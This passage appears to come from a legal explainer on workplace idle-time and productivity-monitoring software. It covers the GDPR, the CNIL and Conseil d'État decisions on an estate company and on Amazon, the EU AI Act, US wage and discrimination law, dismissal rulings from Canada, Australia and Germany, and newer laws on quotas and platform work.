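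This would help the worker in the earlier example whose software counted only 52 of her 120 working minutes as active. Her employer could explain that eleven gaps exceeded the three-minute threshold and that the software counted all 68 minutes in those gaps as idle. If the software had recorded her three twelve-minute gaps as work calls, her active time would have risen from 43% to 73%. She could then look for proof of the calls.

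The GDPR guarantees workers an explanation of how the software reached its score when a decision is covered by Article 22. If a manager genuinely makes the decision, workers can still see their data, but their right to that explanation is less certain.

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million, the largest fine under Article 22, for making automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about those decisions. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. The regulator said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Its investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers.

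Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, ranks the fine as the second-largest yet under the GDPR. Uber called it disproportionate, said that its policies include human reviews and announced an appeal. The drivers' cases concern ratings and fraud rather than idle time, but an employer whose software suspended people for inactivity would face much the same objection. (The EU's Platform Work Directive adds further rules for people who work through apps.)

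In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would weaken one argument available to a dismissed worker, though she would keep the right to ask for human intervention.

### Two French cases about gaps in activity

CNIL, the French data-protection authority, found inactivity measures unlawful in two detailed decisions, one about office computers and the other about Amazon's warehouse scanners. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, later accepted Amazon's measures.

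#### The estate company

On 19 December 2024, CNIL fined a French real estate company €40,000. Its software recorded inactivity whenever an employee working remotely did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company could deduct pay for these periods unless the employee justified them or made up the time. The software also measured time on websites that the company had classified as productive or unproductive, and took regular screenshots, which could capture passwords or private messages.

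The company wanted to measure working time, but CNIL found that the software couldn't do so reliably, because an employee in a meeting or on the telephone may be working without using the computer. In measurement theory, this is poor criterion validity. CNIL treated the monitoring as unlawful mainly because it lacked a legal basis, rather than because it breached the accuracy rule. A tool that doesn't measure working time can hardly be necessary for measuring it.

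Botchorichvili, in *France*, summarises CNIL's position that remote work cannot justify permanent surveillance. The company also failed to carry out an impact assessment, and it used two cameras to record pictures and sound continuously in areas where staff worked and rested.

According to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*, the company said that it had told employees about the software orally and had used the measures for only 11 weeks. CNIL did not accept oral information as sufficient. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) reports that CNIL found the software in use from September 2021 to October 2022. A shorter period of use would not have made the software a better measure of working time.

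#### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon France Logistique used three disputed indicators based on data from its workers' handheld scanners. The first, which Amazon called "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error if someone stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one. "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more. "Latency" recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes and, according to Wolters Kluwer, covered critical moments of the day, such as the start of a shift or the end of a break.

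Amazon told CNIL that idle time usually resulted from a technical fault, a worker needing help with the task, or an excessive unauthorised break. Supervisors could use the data to help workers or move them to other tasks. Amazon also sent workers a letter if they accumulated too much idle time or their weekly performance fell by more than 10%, and sometimes then disciplined them. It kept all the indicators for 31 days.

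CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) summarises the regulator's December 2023 decision to fine Amazon €32 million. CNIL accepted that a business with deadlines as tight as Amazon's could need a scanner system. But it objected that workers might have to justify even very short interruptions, and said that Amazon already had plenty of other real-time data. It considered weekly statistics sufficient for planning, training and assessing staff.

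Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État (ruling no. 492830) reduced the fine to €15 million. The court held that all three indicators served legitimate interests and neither went further than necessary nor infringed too much on workers' privacy and working conditions, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026*, a digest of European rulings. Keeping every indicator for 31 days still broke the data-minimisation rule.

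In passages quoted by PPC Land, a marketing trade outlet, the court stressed that the idle indicator appeared only after more than ten consecutive minutes without a scan, and only during four "direct tasks" that workers carry out with the scanner. It did not cover shorter, more frequent pauses or legally required breaks. The court also read the latency indicator narrowly, as a check just before and after scheduled breaks, whereas CNIL, in its summary, treats it as part of constant monitoring.

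| | Estate company | Amazon France Logistique |
|---|---|---|
| What the software detected | No keyboard or mouse input for 3 to 15 minutes | No scan for more than ten minutes |
| Work it covered | Office work on a computer | Four tasks done with a scanner |
| What the employer inferred | Time not worked | A fault, a need for help or an unauthorised break |
| Possible consequences | Lost pay unless justified or made up | Help, a new task, a letter or discipline |
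| Finding on the measure | Unlawful (CNIL) | Unlawful (CNIL), then lawful (Conseil d'État) |
| Fine | €40,000 | €32 million, cut to €15 million |

#### Why the results differ

How closely the signal relates to the work matters more than the length of the threshold, which can't explain the difference because the estate company's longest setting exceeded Amazon's ten minutes. A worker picking items has to scan them, so ten minutes without a scan usually means something has interrupted the task. But an estate agent can spend ten minutes persuading a buyer over the phone, which may be the most valuable part of the day.

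The estate company also treated the gap as unpaid time by default, whereas Amazon could treat it as a reason to find out what was wrong. Amazon's letters and occasional discipline make this contrast less sharp.

That distinction also helps explain the mixed result for Amazon. A supervisor who wants to help a new picker or replace a broken scanner needs to know about the gap at once, so a weekly total would arrive too late. But there is little need to keep a record of it 31 days later, especially if a weekly summary is enough for training and evaluation. The court said Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for so long.

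Part of the difference may come from who decided. CNIL took a strict view of both systems, and a court then reviewed Amazon's. No court ruling on the estate company's software appears to have been published. That software would still be hard to defend under the court's reasoning, because it covered work that people can do without touching the computer.

The ruling does not entitle warehouses to treat every ten-minute gap as misconduct. If a pallet blocks an aisle for twelve minutes, the indicator may lawfully record that the scanner was inactive, but a letter accusing the picker of taking a break would be wrong. The ruling also does not establish that a ten-minute threshold would be lawful in offices.

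During CNIL's investigation, Amazon promised to raise the idle trigger to 30 minutes, switch off the speed indicator and cut storage to seven days. It may now be free to restore the ten-minute trigger, but not to keep data from every indicator for a month without a better justification.

These two cases matter a lot because few others are public. CNIL's review of 2025, *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026), lists employee monitoring among the main subjects of its penalties. But CNIL published only 12 of its 87 sanction decisions from 2024, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

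### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, applies alongside the GDPR. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion, dismissal or working conditions. A system that performs only a narrow supporting task is sometimes exempt from this category, but not if it profiles people. A productivity score almost certainly counts as profiling, since the GDPR's definition mentions performance at work.

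Many idle timers may fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that starts counting idle time after three minutes without a key press follows such a rule, as does one that multiplies hours by fixed weights. The estate company could have broken the GDPR even with a simple timer like this.

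Software marketed as AI doesn't necessarily meet the legal definition. WebWork, for example, calls its copying of other customers' labels AI, but the method may be too simple to qualify. A model that classifies screenshots as work or non-work is much more likely to qualify. A product can also combine a fixed idle threshold with a learned model that assigns productivity categories.

Vendors of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The accuracy requirement could be important because vendors of monitoring software seldom publish error rates. But the Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for workplace monitoring, and a vendor might report overall accuracy without revealing how many of the flagged workers had been working.

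Employers will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. National law in some countries also requires them to consult a works council. If a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects a worker, she can ask for a clear explanation of its role. This right also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so it would fill part of the gap that Article 22 leaves. An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rate its staff may take on the vendor's duties as well.

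These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems. The postponement depended on formal adoption and publication, so employers can confirm the date in the Act's current consolidated text. A system already in use when the duties start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

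The ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines also treat the way a person types as biometric data. Software that infers frustration from a worker's typing rhythm could therefore be illegal, but counting key presses would not breach the ban. Using a webcam to check whether a face is present doesn't infer an emotion either, though it must still comply with the GDPR.

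### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR's main principles after leaving the EU. In October 2023, its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers. The regulator discourages employers from relying on consent, and tells them to choose the least intrusive method and inform workers about the monitoring. It also warns that people expect more privacy at home than in the office. An employer that used the contract reader's webcam to find out why she wasn't typing would therefore need a strong reason.

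The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rule on automated decisions. It became law in June 2025, and the relevant part took effect on 5 February 2026. British employers can now rely on most legal bases, including ordinary legitimate interests, to make solely automated decisions that have significant effects. They must tell the worker about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

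Suppose software automatically withholds a bonus from anyone whose active time falls below 60%. In the EU, the employer could do this only under one of Article 22's three exceptions. In Britain, it could rely on its legitimate interests if it passed the balancing test and provided the safeguards. The British worker could challenge the result, but only after the software had decided against her. Under the new Act, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so this one would still count as solely automated if a manager approved every result without reading it.

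California's privacy law has fully covered employees' data since January 2023. It applies to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $27 million and to some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data, but not to government bodies or most non-profits. Workers can ask to see and correct their data, and businesses may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover hiring, pay, promotion, the allocation of work, suspension and dismissal, but only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

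In California, a decision falls outside these rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A supervisor who sees only a list of low scorers and a button marked "approve" would not meet these conditions.

When the rules apply, the employer must give notice beforehand and explain on request how the technology worked in the worker's case. The worker can also opt out, with exceptions. For a dismissal, the employer can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. For pay and the allocation of work, it can refuse if the technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this last exception would presumably need evidence that its productivity score measures what it is supposed to.

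An earlier draft would have let workers opt out of some profiling at work even if it led to no decision, but the agency dropped that provision in 2025. The opt-out therefore does not cover software that only scores people. Employers must still carry out a risk assessment if they systematically observe workers and use software to infer their performance. For monitoring that began before 2026, the deadline is 31 December 2027.

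| | European Union | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated dismissal | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data | Allowed with notice and either an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Assessment of risks | Before high-risk monitoring starts | Before high-risk monitoring starts | Before new monitoring; by 31 December 2027 for monitoring that began before 2026 |
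| Start of the current rules on automated decisions | 25 May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |

A worker dismissed automatically by software would be best protected in the EU. If a manager made the decision after genuinely considering her explanation, the rules on automated decisions would not apply in any of the three places. She could still ask for her data and dispute a false idle label, but whether the dismissal was lawful would depend mostly on employment law.

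## What do employment and labour laws say about pay, dismissal and discrimination?

Employment law mostly regulates what an employer does after software labels a worker's time as idle, such as withholding pay or dismissing her. Her chances of winning a claim therefore depend on what the employer did and where she works. In the United States, an hourly worker whose employer docks her pay for a short gap in activity often has a good claim for the money, but she may have no claim if the employer dismisses her over the same gap.

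### Losing pay for idle minutes

The main US wage law, the Fair Labor Standards Act, requires employers to pay covered workers at least the federal minimum wage for every hour worked, and one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 in a week. Time counts as hours worked if the employer requires or allows the work and has reason to know about it, regardless of how much the worker gets done.

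Suppose software records 12 idle minutes for an hourly worker and her employer does not pay her for them. Whether those minutes count as hours worked depends on what she was doing.

| What she was doing | Federal rule | Do the 12 minutes count? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a printed contract | Work the employer allows | Yes |
| Standing by while a pallet blocks the aisle | Waiting on duty | Yes |
| Getting a coffee | Short rest break | Yes |
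| Stretching an authorised 15-minute break to 27 minutes, against a clear rule | Unauthorised extension of a break | Probably not |

Waiting counts as working time if the worker is "engaged to wait", meaning she has to stay available. A picker standing by a blocked aisle is engaged to wait. She would be off duty if her supervisor told her beforehand that she could leave until a set time, and she had long enough to use the time as she liked. Similarly, an hourly worker who must stay at her desk until an AI agent finishes a task is probably working, even if she does nothing in the meantime.

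The US federal regulation *§ 785.18 Rest* (eCFR) counts breaks of 5 to about 20 minutes as hours worked, because they help employees work efficiently. Employers can't offset these breaks against other paid time, such as waiting time.

So the employer would usually owe her for the 12 minutes even if the software correctly recorded that she wasn't working. The default idle thresholds of the products described earlier range from 2 to 20 minutes. An employer that automatically deducted pay for every gap longer than two minutes would deduct it for many breaks that federal rules treat as working time.

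According to Justia's *Secretary United States Department of Labor v. American Future Systems Inc* (2017), a company that sold business publications by telephone used to give its sales staff two paid 15-minute breaks a day. In 2009 it ended these breaks and instead let staff log off at any time, for as long as they liked, without pay. Epstein Becker Green's *Third Circuit Court of Appeals Concludes That Employees Must Be Paid*, a law firm's account of the case, adds that the company stopped paying anyone who was logged off for more than 90 seconds. This cut-off worked much like an idle threshold.

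In *Secretary United States Department of Labor v. American Future Systems, Inc*, Judge McKee held for a federal appeals court that employers must pay for all rest breaks of 20 minutes or less, even though the company argued that its staff were free of all duties while logged off and could leave the building. The Supreme Court declined the company's request to review the ruling in June 2018 (*Am. Future Sys., Inc. v. Acosta*, 2018). That refusal didn't endorse the ruling, so it binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The regulation applies nationwide, but courts elsewhere could read the law differently.

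An employer can still discipline a worker it thinks takes too many breaks, and it can refuse to pay for some extra break time. The Department of Labor's *Field Operations Handbook* excludes unauthorised extensions of authorised breaks from hours worked, but only if the employer has clearly told staff how long the break may last, that taking longer is against the rules and that it will punish anyone who does. An idle threshold hidden in the software's settings would not meet that condition.

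Breaks longer than about 20 minutes are unpaid if the worker is completely off duty and can use the time as they like. A 25-minute gap in keyboard activity could be an unpaid lunch or a client meeting, so the employer has to find out which. Software that automatically deducts a half-hour lunch can also leave work unpaid when someone works through the break.

#### When the deduction breaks federal law

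Even when a deduction is wrong under these rules, the worker may have no federal claim, because the Fair Labor Standards Act guarantees only the minimum wage and overtime. Suppose she earns $20 an hour and loses 12 minutes' pay a day, or an hour's pay over a five-day week. For 40 hours of work, she gets $780 instead of $800. That averages $19.50 an hour, far above the federal minimum of $7.25, so most federal courts would find no violation. She would have to rely on her contract or on state wage law, which often requires employers to pay the agreed rate for every hour.

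In a 45-hour week, the missing hour would be overtime, so her employer would owe her $30 under federal law. A court can double the amount, and she can normally claim unpaid wages from the past two years, or three if the violation was wilful. Workers on the minimum wage can claim for any deduction that leaves their average pay for the week below it.

Employers generally can't dock part of a day's salary for idle time from salaried professionals who are exempt from overtime. An employer that makes a practice of doing so can lose the exemption.

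#### The withdrawn guidance on AI and wages

In April 2024, the Department of Labor applied these rules to monitoring software. Looman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace*, told the department's investigators that keystrokes, eye movements and internet browsing are "not determinative" of whether someone is working. She also warned that location tracking could miss work done elsewhere, such as a builder's trip to collect tools before going to the site.

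That guidance no longer applies. The Department of Labor's official list, *Field Assistance Bulletins*, marks it as withdrawn because President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. The withdrawal removed a clear statement of how the department would treat idle-time software, but it did not change the Act or the regulations on waiting and short breaks. The department's 2023 bulletin on telework, which applies the short-break rule to people working from home, is still on the list. A worker can therefore make the same argument from the regulations, but can no longer cite the department's application of them to keystroke data.

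### Dismissal on the evidence of a log

In almost all of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason that no law or contract forbids, including a mistaken idle reading. Union contracts often require a good reason, and many public employees have similar protection. After Amazon dismissed Dayana Santos over time off task, she persuaded a judge that the company hadn't proved its case, but the dispute was about unemployment benefits, not her job.

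Employers in Canada, Australia and Germany more often have to defend a dismissal before a court or tribunal. In three rulings from those countries, activity logs were an important part of the employer's case.

#### The accountant in British Columbia

Karlee Besse, the Canadian accountant whose employer won back some of her wages, worked from home for Reach CPA. She was already meeting her manager weekly about her work when Reach installed the tracking program TimeCamp on her laptop in February 2022. The firm later noticed that she had claimed time for a file she hadn't worked on. It compared her timesheets with about a month of TimeCamp data and found 50.76 hours that she had claimed but did not appear to have worked, or roughly two hours per working day.

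Stewart decided *Besse v. Reach CPA Inc* (2023) for a small-claims tribunal. Besse said that she had done much of the work on paper, which TimeCamp could not record. Reach responded with its printing data, which showed that she hadn't printed enough for this to be true. It added that she would eventually have had to enter the results of paper work into the firm's software, but the data showed no sign that she had. Besse had also said in a recorded meeting, "I've plugged time to files that I didn't touch".

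The tribunal held that Reach had just cause to dismiss her. It ordered her to pay C$2,756.89, including C$1,506.34 for the unaccounted hours. Most of the rest was an advance she had not repaid.

The tribunal examined TimeCamp's accuracy only lightly. Reach supplied videos showing how the program logged documents and websites, and Besse didn't dispute them. Nobody independently compared the log with a known day's work. Reach itself decided which activities counted as work and did the subtraction. The figure of 50.76 hours is therefore less reliable than the finding that she claimed time she hadn't worked, which her admission supports.

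Reach's evidence was still much better than an idle timer would have provided. Reach compared particular claims with particular files and looked for the results that work done on paper should have left behind. An employer could do the same for the contract reader by checking whether she later sent comments on the contract.

#### The insurance consultant in Australia

Suzie Cheikho had worked for Insurance Australia Group (IAG) for almost 18 years when it dismissed her in February 2023. IAG had reviewed her laptop use at home between October and December 2022. The law firm Coleman Greig reports that the review found no keystrokes in more than 117 hours in October and 143 hours in November. The November figure equals about nineteen working days of seven and a half hours.

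The review covered 49 working days, according to HRM Asia's *Employee in Australia fired over WFH inactivity*. IAG concluded that Cheikho had worked less than her rostered hours on 44 of them, started late on 47 and finished early on 29. It also accused her of missing deadlines and meetings, failing to complete tasks and being impossible to contact.

Cheikho told the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, that IAG had planned to remove her and had targeted her because of her mental health. *Ex-IAG employee loses unfair dismissal case over WFH inactivity* reports that a letter from her doctor said a diagnosed condition had significantly affected her sleep, memory and functioning. On 21 July 2023, the Commission upheld her dismissal for serious misconduct, according to the law firm Hunt & Hunt's *FWC confirm Employers right to monitor employees WFH* (2023). Insurance Business'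 *Ex-IAG consultant says she’s getting harassed over unfair dismissal* quotes the Commission's deputy president, Thomas Roberts, as accepting that the causes of her disconnection from work were "serious and real".

Nobody appears to have independently tested the keystroke data, but occasional errors of a few minutes could not explain gaps this large. Someone can read for an hour without typing, though it is hard to see how a consultant could do her job for the equivalent of nineteen days without pressing a key. The missed meetings and deadlines also support the conclusion without relying on the log.

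#### The web developer in Germany

A German IT company dismissed a web developer after monitoring his computer with a keylogger, a program that recorded every key press and also took regular screenshots. The company found that he had been programming and playing a science-fiction game and handling emails for his father's firm, although his employer banned private use of its computers (Schreiner, 2018, *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit*).

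The developer admitted to some of this. He said he had spent at most three hours on the game over several months and at most ten minutes a day on the emails, all during breaks or when he had nothing to do. The company said the log proved much more.

Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on 27 July 2017 that the company could not use the keylogger's log. The company had told staff that it would save their internet traffic, and nobody objected. But the court held that silence isn't consent and that the company had understated the extent of the monitoring in its notice. It compared permanent keylogging to constant video surveillance. A company could justify such monitoring only with a concrete suspicion, based on facts, of a crime or another serious breach of duty, according to the German legal report *Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017). Without the log, the company couldn't prove enough misconduct,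 and the developer got his job back.

The court objected to how the company had obtained the evidence, so it never had to decide whether the log was accurate. The objection would have applied even if the log had been completely accurate.

The ruling leaves German employers other options. Schreiner notes that the court would have allowed the company to check browser histories, even without a suspicion. A month before that ruling, in Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017), a case about surveillance by a private detective, the same court held that covert monitoring can be lawful when the employer has a concrete suspicion of serious wrongdoing. In June 2023, it also allowed an employer to use footage from an openly installed camera as evidence of deliberate misconduct, even if the recording didn't fully comply with data-protection law. German courts may therefore consider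 some unlawfully collected logs.

Courts in other countries may be less willing to exclude such evidence. An Austrian lawyer commenting on the keylogger case thought Austria's Supreme Court would probably have found the monitoring unlawful but still let the employer use the results.

#### How much the logs mattered

| | Besse | Cheikho | German developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log showed | Less time on client files than she claimed | Whole hours without a key press | Private use of the computer |
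| Other evidence | Printing data, no uploaded work, an admission | Missed deadlines and meetings, unfinished tasks | His partial admission |
| Was its accuracy tested? | Only through the employer's videos | Apparently not | No, because the court excluded it |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal upheld | Job restored |

In the two cases the employer won, the log matched other evidence of a serious problem. Neither tribunal had to consider a worker who met her deadlines and answered her messages but had a high total of idle minutes. These rulings therefore give little support to an employer that dismisses someone on an idle-time score alone. They also suggest that a worker who challenges a log needs more than a general complaint about the software. Emails, call records or finished documents from the disputed hours would be much more persuasive.

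### Discrimination

An employer can discriminate even when it applies the same rule to everyone. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination in Europe and disparate impact in the United States. The worker has to show that the rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as a disability, at a particular disadvantage. The employer can then defend the rule by showing that it serves a genuine business need. The worker may still win if a less harmful rule would meet that need just as well.

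Suppose a warehouse warns everyone who has more than 45 idle minutes in a day, and over a year it warns 81 of its 900 non-disabled workers (9%) and 27 of its 100 disabled workers (27%). A disabled worker is then three times as likely to receive a warning, and the employer would have to explain why it needs this limit. Evidence that the software records work as idle time would weaken the employer's defence, because a measure that doesn't identify idle workers does little to meet a business need.

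However, the law doesn't protect people merely because they are misjudged. Software that mistakes reading for idleness is unfair to people who read a lot, but they are not a protected group. They would have a discrimination claim only if their department had, for example, an unusually large share of older workers or women.

American workers now get less federal help with disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these cases low priority, and the agency that enforces employment discrimination law later decided to close its pending complaints of this kind. The law did not change, so workers and states can still sue.

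#### Adjusting a target for disability or pregnancy

Employers also have a duty to adjust working conditions for individuals, called reasonable accommodation in the United States. A disabled worker can rely on this duty without statistics about other people. Since June 2023, the federal Pregnant Workers Fairness Act has applied a similar duty to pregnancy for employers with at least 15 workers, who can refuse an adjustment only if it would cause undue hardship.

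An extra break is of limited use if the target stays the same, as with the prayer breaks at Amazon. If a packer needs two 15-minute medical breaks in an eight-hour shift, reducing her target from 800 items to 750 would mean she has to pack at the same hourly rate as her colleagues.

It is more contentious whether the employer must also accept a lower rate. Under longstanding federal guidance on disability, employers don't have to lower a production standard that applies to everyone in the job, though they must provide adjustments that help a disabled worker meet it. Amazon could cite this to defend a uniform rate. In Britain, however, a reasonable adjustment can include changing a target or the point at which discipline begins.

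The American guidance gives employers a weaker defence for idle thresholds. If a lawyer dictates a report and the software records the hour as idle, the employer can correct how it measures her time without lowering any production standard, because she has produced the report.

#### New Jersey's lawsuit against Amazon

New Jersey's lawsuit against Amazon, filed on 22 October 2025, relies on both of these duties. Investigators from the state's civil-rights agency reviewed a random sample of more than 27,000 requests for adjustments made by warehouse workers over two years. The New Jersey Attorney General alleges that Amazon's written policy forbids any adjustment of rate, productivity or quality for an accommodation, even while a request is pending. The state also alleges that Amazon's computers trigger write-ups for the lowest performers at each site without human review. If so, working more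 slowly because of an approved adjustment could be enough to get someone written up.

The complaint describes a pregnant employee who asked for standard restrictions on her work. Amazon wrongly closed her request for lack of paperwork, gave her three warnings for poor productivity and dismissed her three days after her second request. Amazon's internal investigation did not confirm that she was dismissed because of her pregnancy, but the company reinstated her with back pay.

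Amazon allowed another pregnant worker to take extra breaks and avoid lifting anything over 15 pounds. According to the complaint, her manager told her to weigh each item before lifting it, because the system couldn't show her the weight in advance. Amazon dismissed her less than a month later for not packing enough. The count may have been correct, but it covered time she spent weighing items on her manager's instructions.

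No court has tested the state's allegations. Amazon told NJBIZ that claims that it doesn't follow the law "are simply not true" (*NJ sues Amazon over worker discrimination claims*). Amazon's own investigations and the reinstatement are better evidence than the general accusations, but so far only the state's description of them is public. Individual cases also can't establish a disparate impact. To show one, New Jersey would have to compare how often disabled workers and their colleagues are disciplined, and the complaint doesn't give those rates.

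The state wants penalties, damages and an order changing Amazon's practices. In August 2026, the state's new attorney general said the case was continuing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.J. attorney general sues Amazon over delivery driver network* (2026).

The proposed class action that former Amazon workers filed in September 2026 relies on the federal Pregnant Workers Fairness Act rather than New Jersey law. One of them, Willamina Barclay, says she left Amazon's warehouse in Rochester, New York, in a wheelchair and went to hospital with a pregnancy-related emergency, and that Amazon warned her the next day that she could lose her job (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Accused in Lawsuit of Systematic Discrimination Against Pregnant Employees*, 2026). Amazon denies the accusations. As far as public reports show, the court has not decided whether the case can proceed on behalf of workers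 nationwide.

### Publishing a worker's ranking

A productivity ranking can also be unlawful because of how the employer uses it, even if every figure is correct. In June 2026, Brazil's Superior Labour Court ordered the bank Itaú and its health foundation to pay 5,000 reais to a business manager in São Paulo. They had repeatedly circulated productivity rankings of employees, by email according to the newspaper Correio da Manhã (2026), and she felt humiliated by the exposure. CBIC's *Radar Trabalhista* (2026), a Brazilian industry newsletter, reports that the court treated this as an abuse of the employer's power to direct its staff.

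The ruling doesn't concern the remote workers Itaú dismissed in 2025, and it didn't depend on whether the rankings were accurate. An employer could avoid this particular problem by showing each worker only her own figures. The sum is small for a bank of Itaú's size, but other employees on the same lists could bring similar claims.

### Collective rights over monitoring

Most of these claims arise after a worker has lost something, but German works councils can intervene before the software is switched on. Employees elect these councils to represent them within a company, and the Works Constitution Act gives the councils a say over the introduction and use of technology designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer bought it for, so a security program that also logs idle time is covered.

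The employer can't introduce the system without the works council's agreement. If they fail to agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can use this power to negotiate a longer idle threshold for jobs that involve a lot of reading, or a ban on using the data for discipline. It can also have an outside expert assess an AI system at the employer's expense. But the agreement can't authorise monitoring that breaches the GDPR. Many smaller companies also have no works council.

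Austria goes further by requiring employers without a works council to get each employee's consent for monitoring that affects human dignity, according to the Austrian comment on the keylogger case.

American workers have no equivalent of works councils. A unionised employer generally has to bargain over new monitoring that could lead to discipline, but most private-sector workers don't belong to a union. Federal labour law also protects workers without a union when they act together, for example by discussing their pay. Employers may not spy on such activity or punish people for it.

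In October 2022, Jennifer Abruzzo proposed a stronger rule. She was then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the official who decides which cases to bring before the board. She wanted the board to presume that an employer breaks the law if its monitoring and automated management, taken together, would tend to stop a reasonable worker from engaging in protected activity. Constant tracking of idle time might have met this test, since workers can hardly discuss their working conditions if every pause counts against them.

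Her successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The memo was never binding law, so its withdrawal didn't legalise anything. The older ban on spying and the duty to bargain still apply. But a worker who believes that general productivity tracking discourages organising can no longer expect the board's lawyers to argue for Abruzzo's presumption.

### Newer laws aimed at productivity systems

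Some legislatures have written rules specifically for quotas and automated management. Only some of these rules are in force.

| Law | Whom it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's warehouse-quota law (AB 701) | Workers at large warehouse employers | In force since January 2022 |
| New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act | Workers at large warehouse employers | In force since June 2023 |
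| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| New South Wales's digital work systems law | Workers in the state, in any industry | Passed in early 2026; duties start when the government proclaims them |
| California's "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 7) | Workers in the state | Vetoed in October 2025 |

#### Warehouse quotas

California's law applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. They must describe each quota in writing, including any penalty for missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. Time spent complying with safety rules counts as productive. If safety rules require a picker to clear a spill and it takes her five minutes, the employer can't count those minutes as unproductive.

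A worker who thinks a quota has interfered with these rights can request a description of the quota and the last 90 days of data on her own work speed. If her employer punishes her within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. New York's law is similar, and it also lets workers request combined data on colleagues doing similar work, which could help a disabled worker show that the quota puts her at a disadvantage.

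The definition of a quota may limit these laws. In June 2024, California's labour commissioner announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it has no fixed quotas and instead compares workers with their colleagues. If a court agreed, employers could avoid the law by disciplining the slowest workers instead of setting a number. Workers might then know even less about the pace they need to keep.

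#### Platform workers in Europe

The EU directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, whether or not they are employees. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision, or for refusing to pay, and answer a request for review within two weeks. It must also assess the effects of its automated systems at least every two years. The directive bans platforms from collecting data while people are not working or offering to work, and from processing data on their emotional state.

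A directive takes effect mainly through national law. If a country missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, a rider there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. The directive also doesn't protect an office worker whose ordinary employer tracks her idle time.

An international agreement may eventually extend protection for platform workers beyond Europe. TRT-MG (2026), a bulletin from a Brazilian labour court, reports that the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, approved its first agreement on decent platform work in June 2026. Such agreements bind only the countries that ratify them.

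#### Monitoring as a safety risk

The Australian state of New South Wales instead treats productivity systems as a matter of health and safety. Its new law covers algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and other software that allocate work. Businesses must make sure, as far as reasonably practicable, that these systems don't put workers' health at risk. They must consider whether a system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance or discrimination. Union officials who suspect a breach will be able to inspect the system.

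This could help workers even when the software's record of their idle time is accurate. For example, an employer may be in breach if a target is so tight that people skip bathroom breaks to meet it. The duty depends on what is reasonable, so its effect on idle thresholds will be uncertain until regulators or courts apply it. The law's provisions take effect on dates set by proclamation, so employers need to check the state's legislation register to see which ones apply. An older state law already requires employers to give 14 days' notice before they start monitoring computers.

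#### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have had to review the output and other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation. Employers would also have had to tell workers which systems they used.

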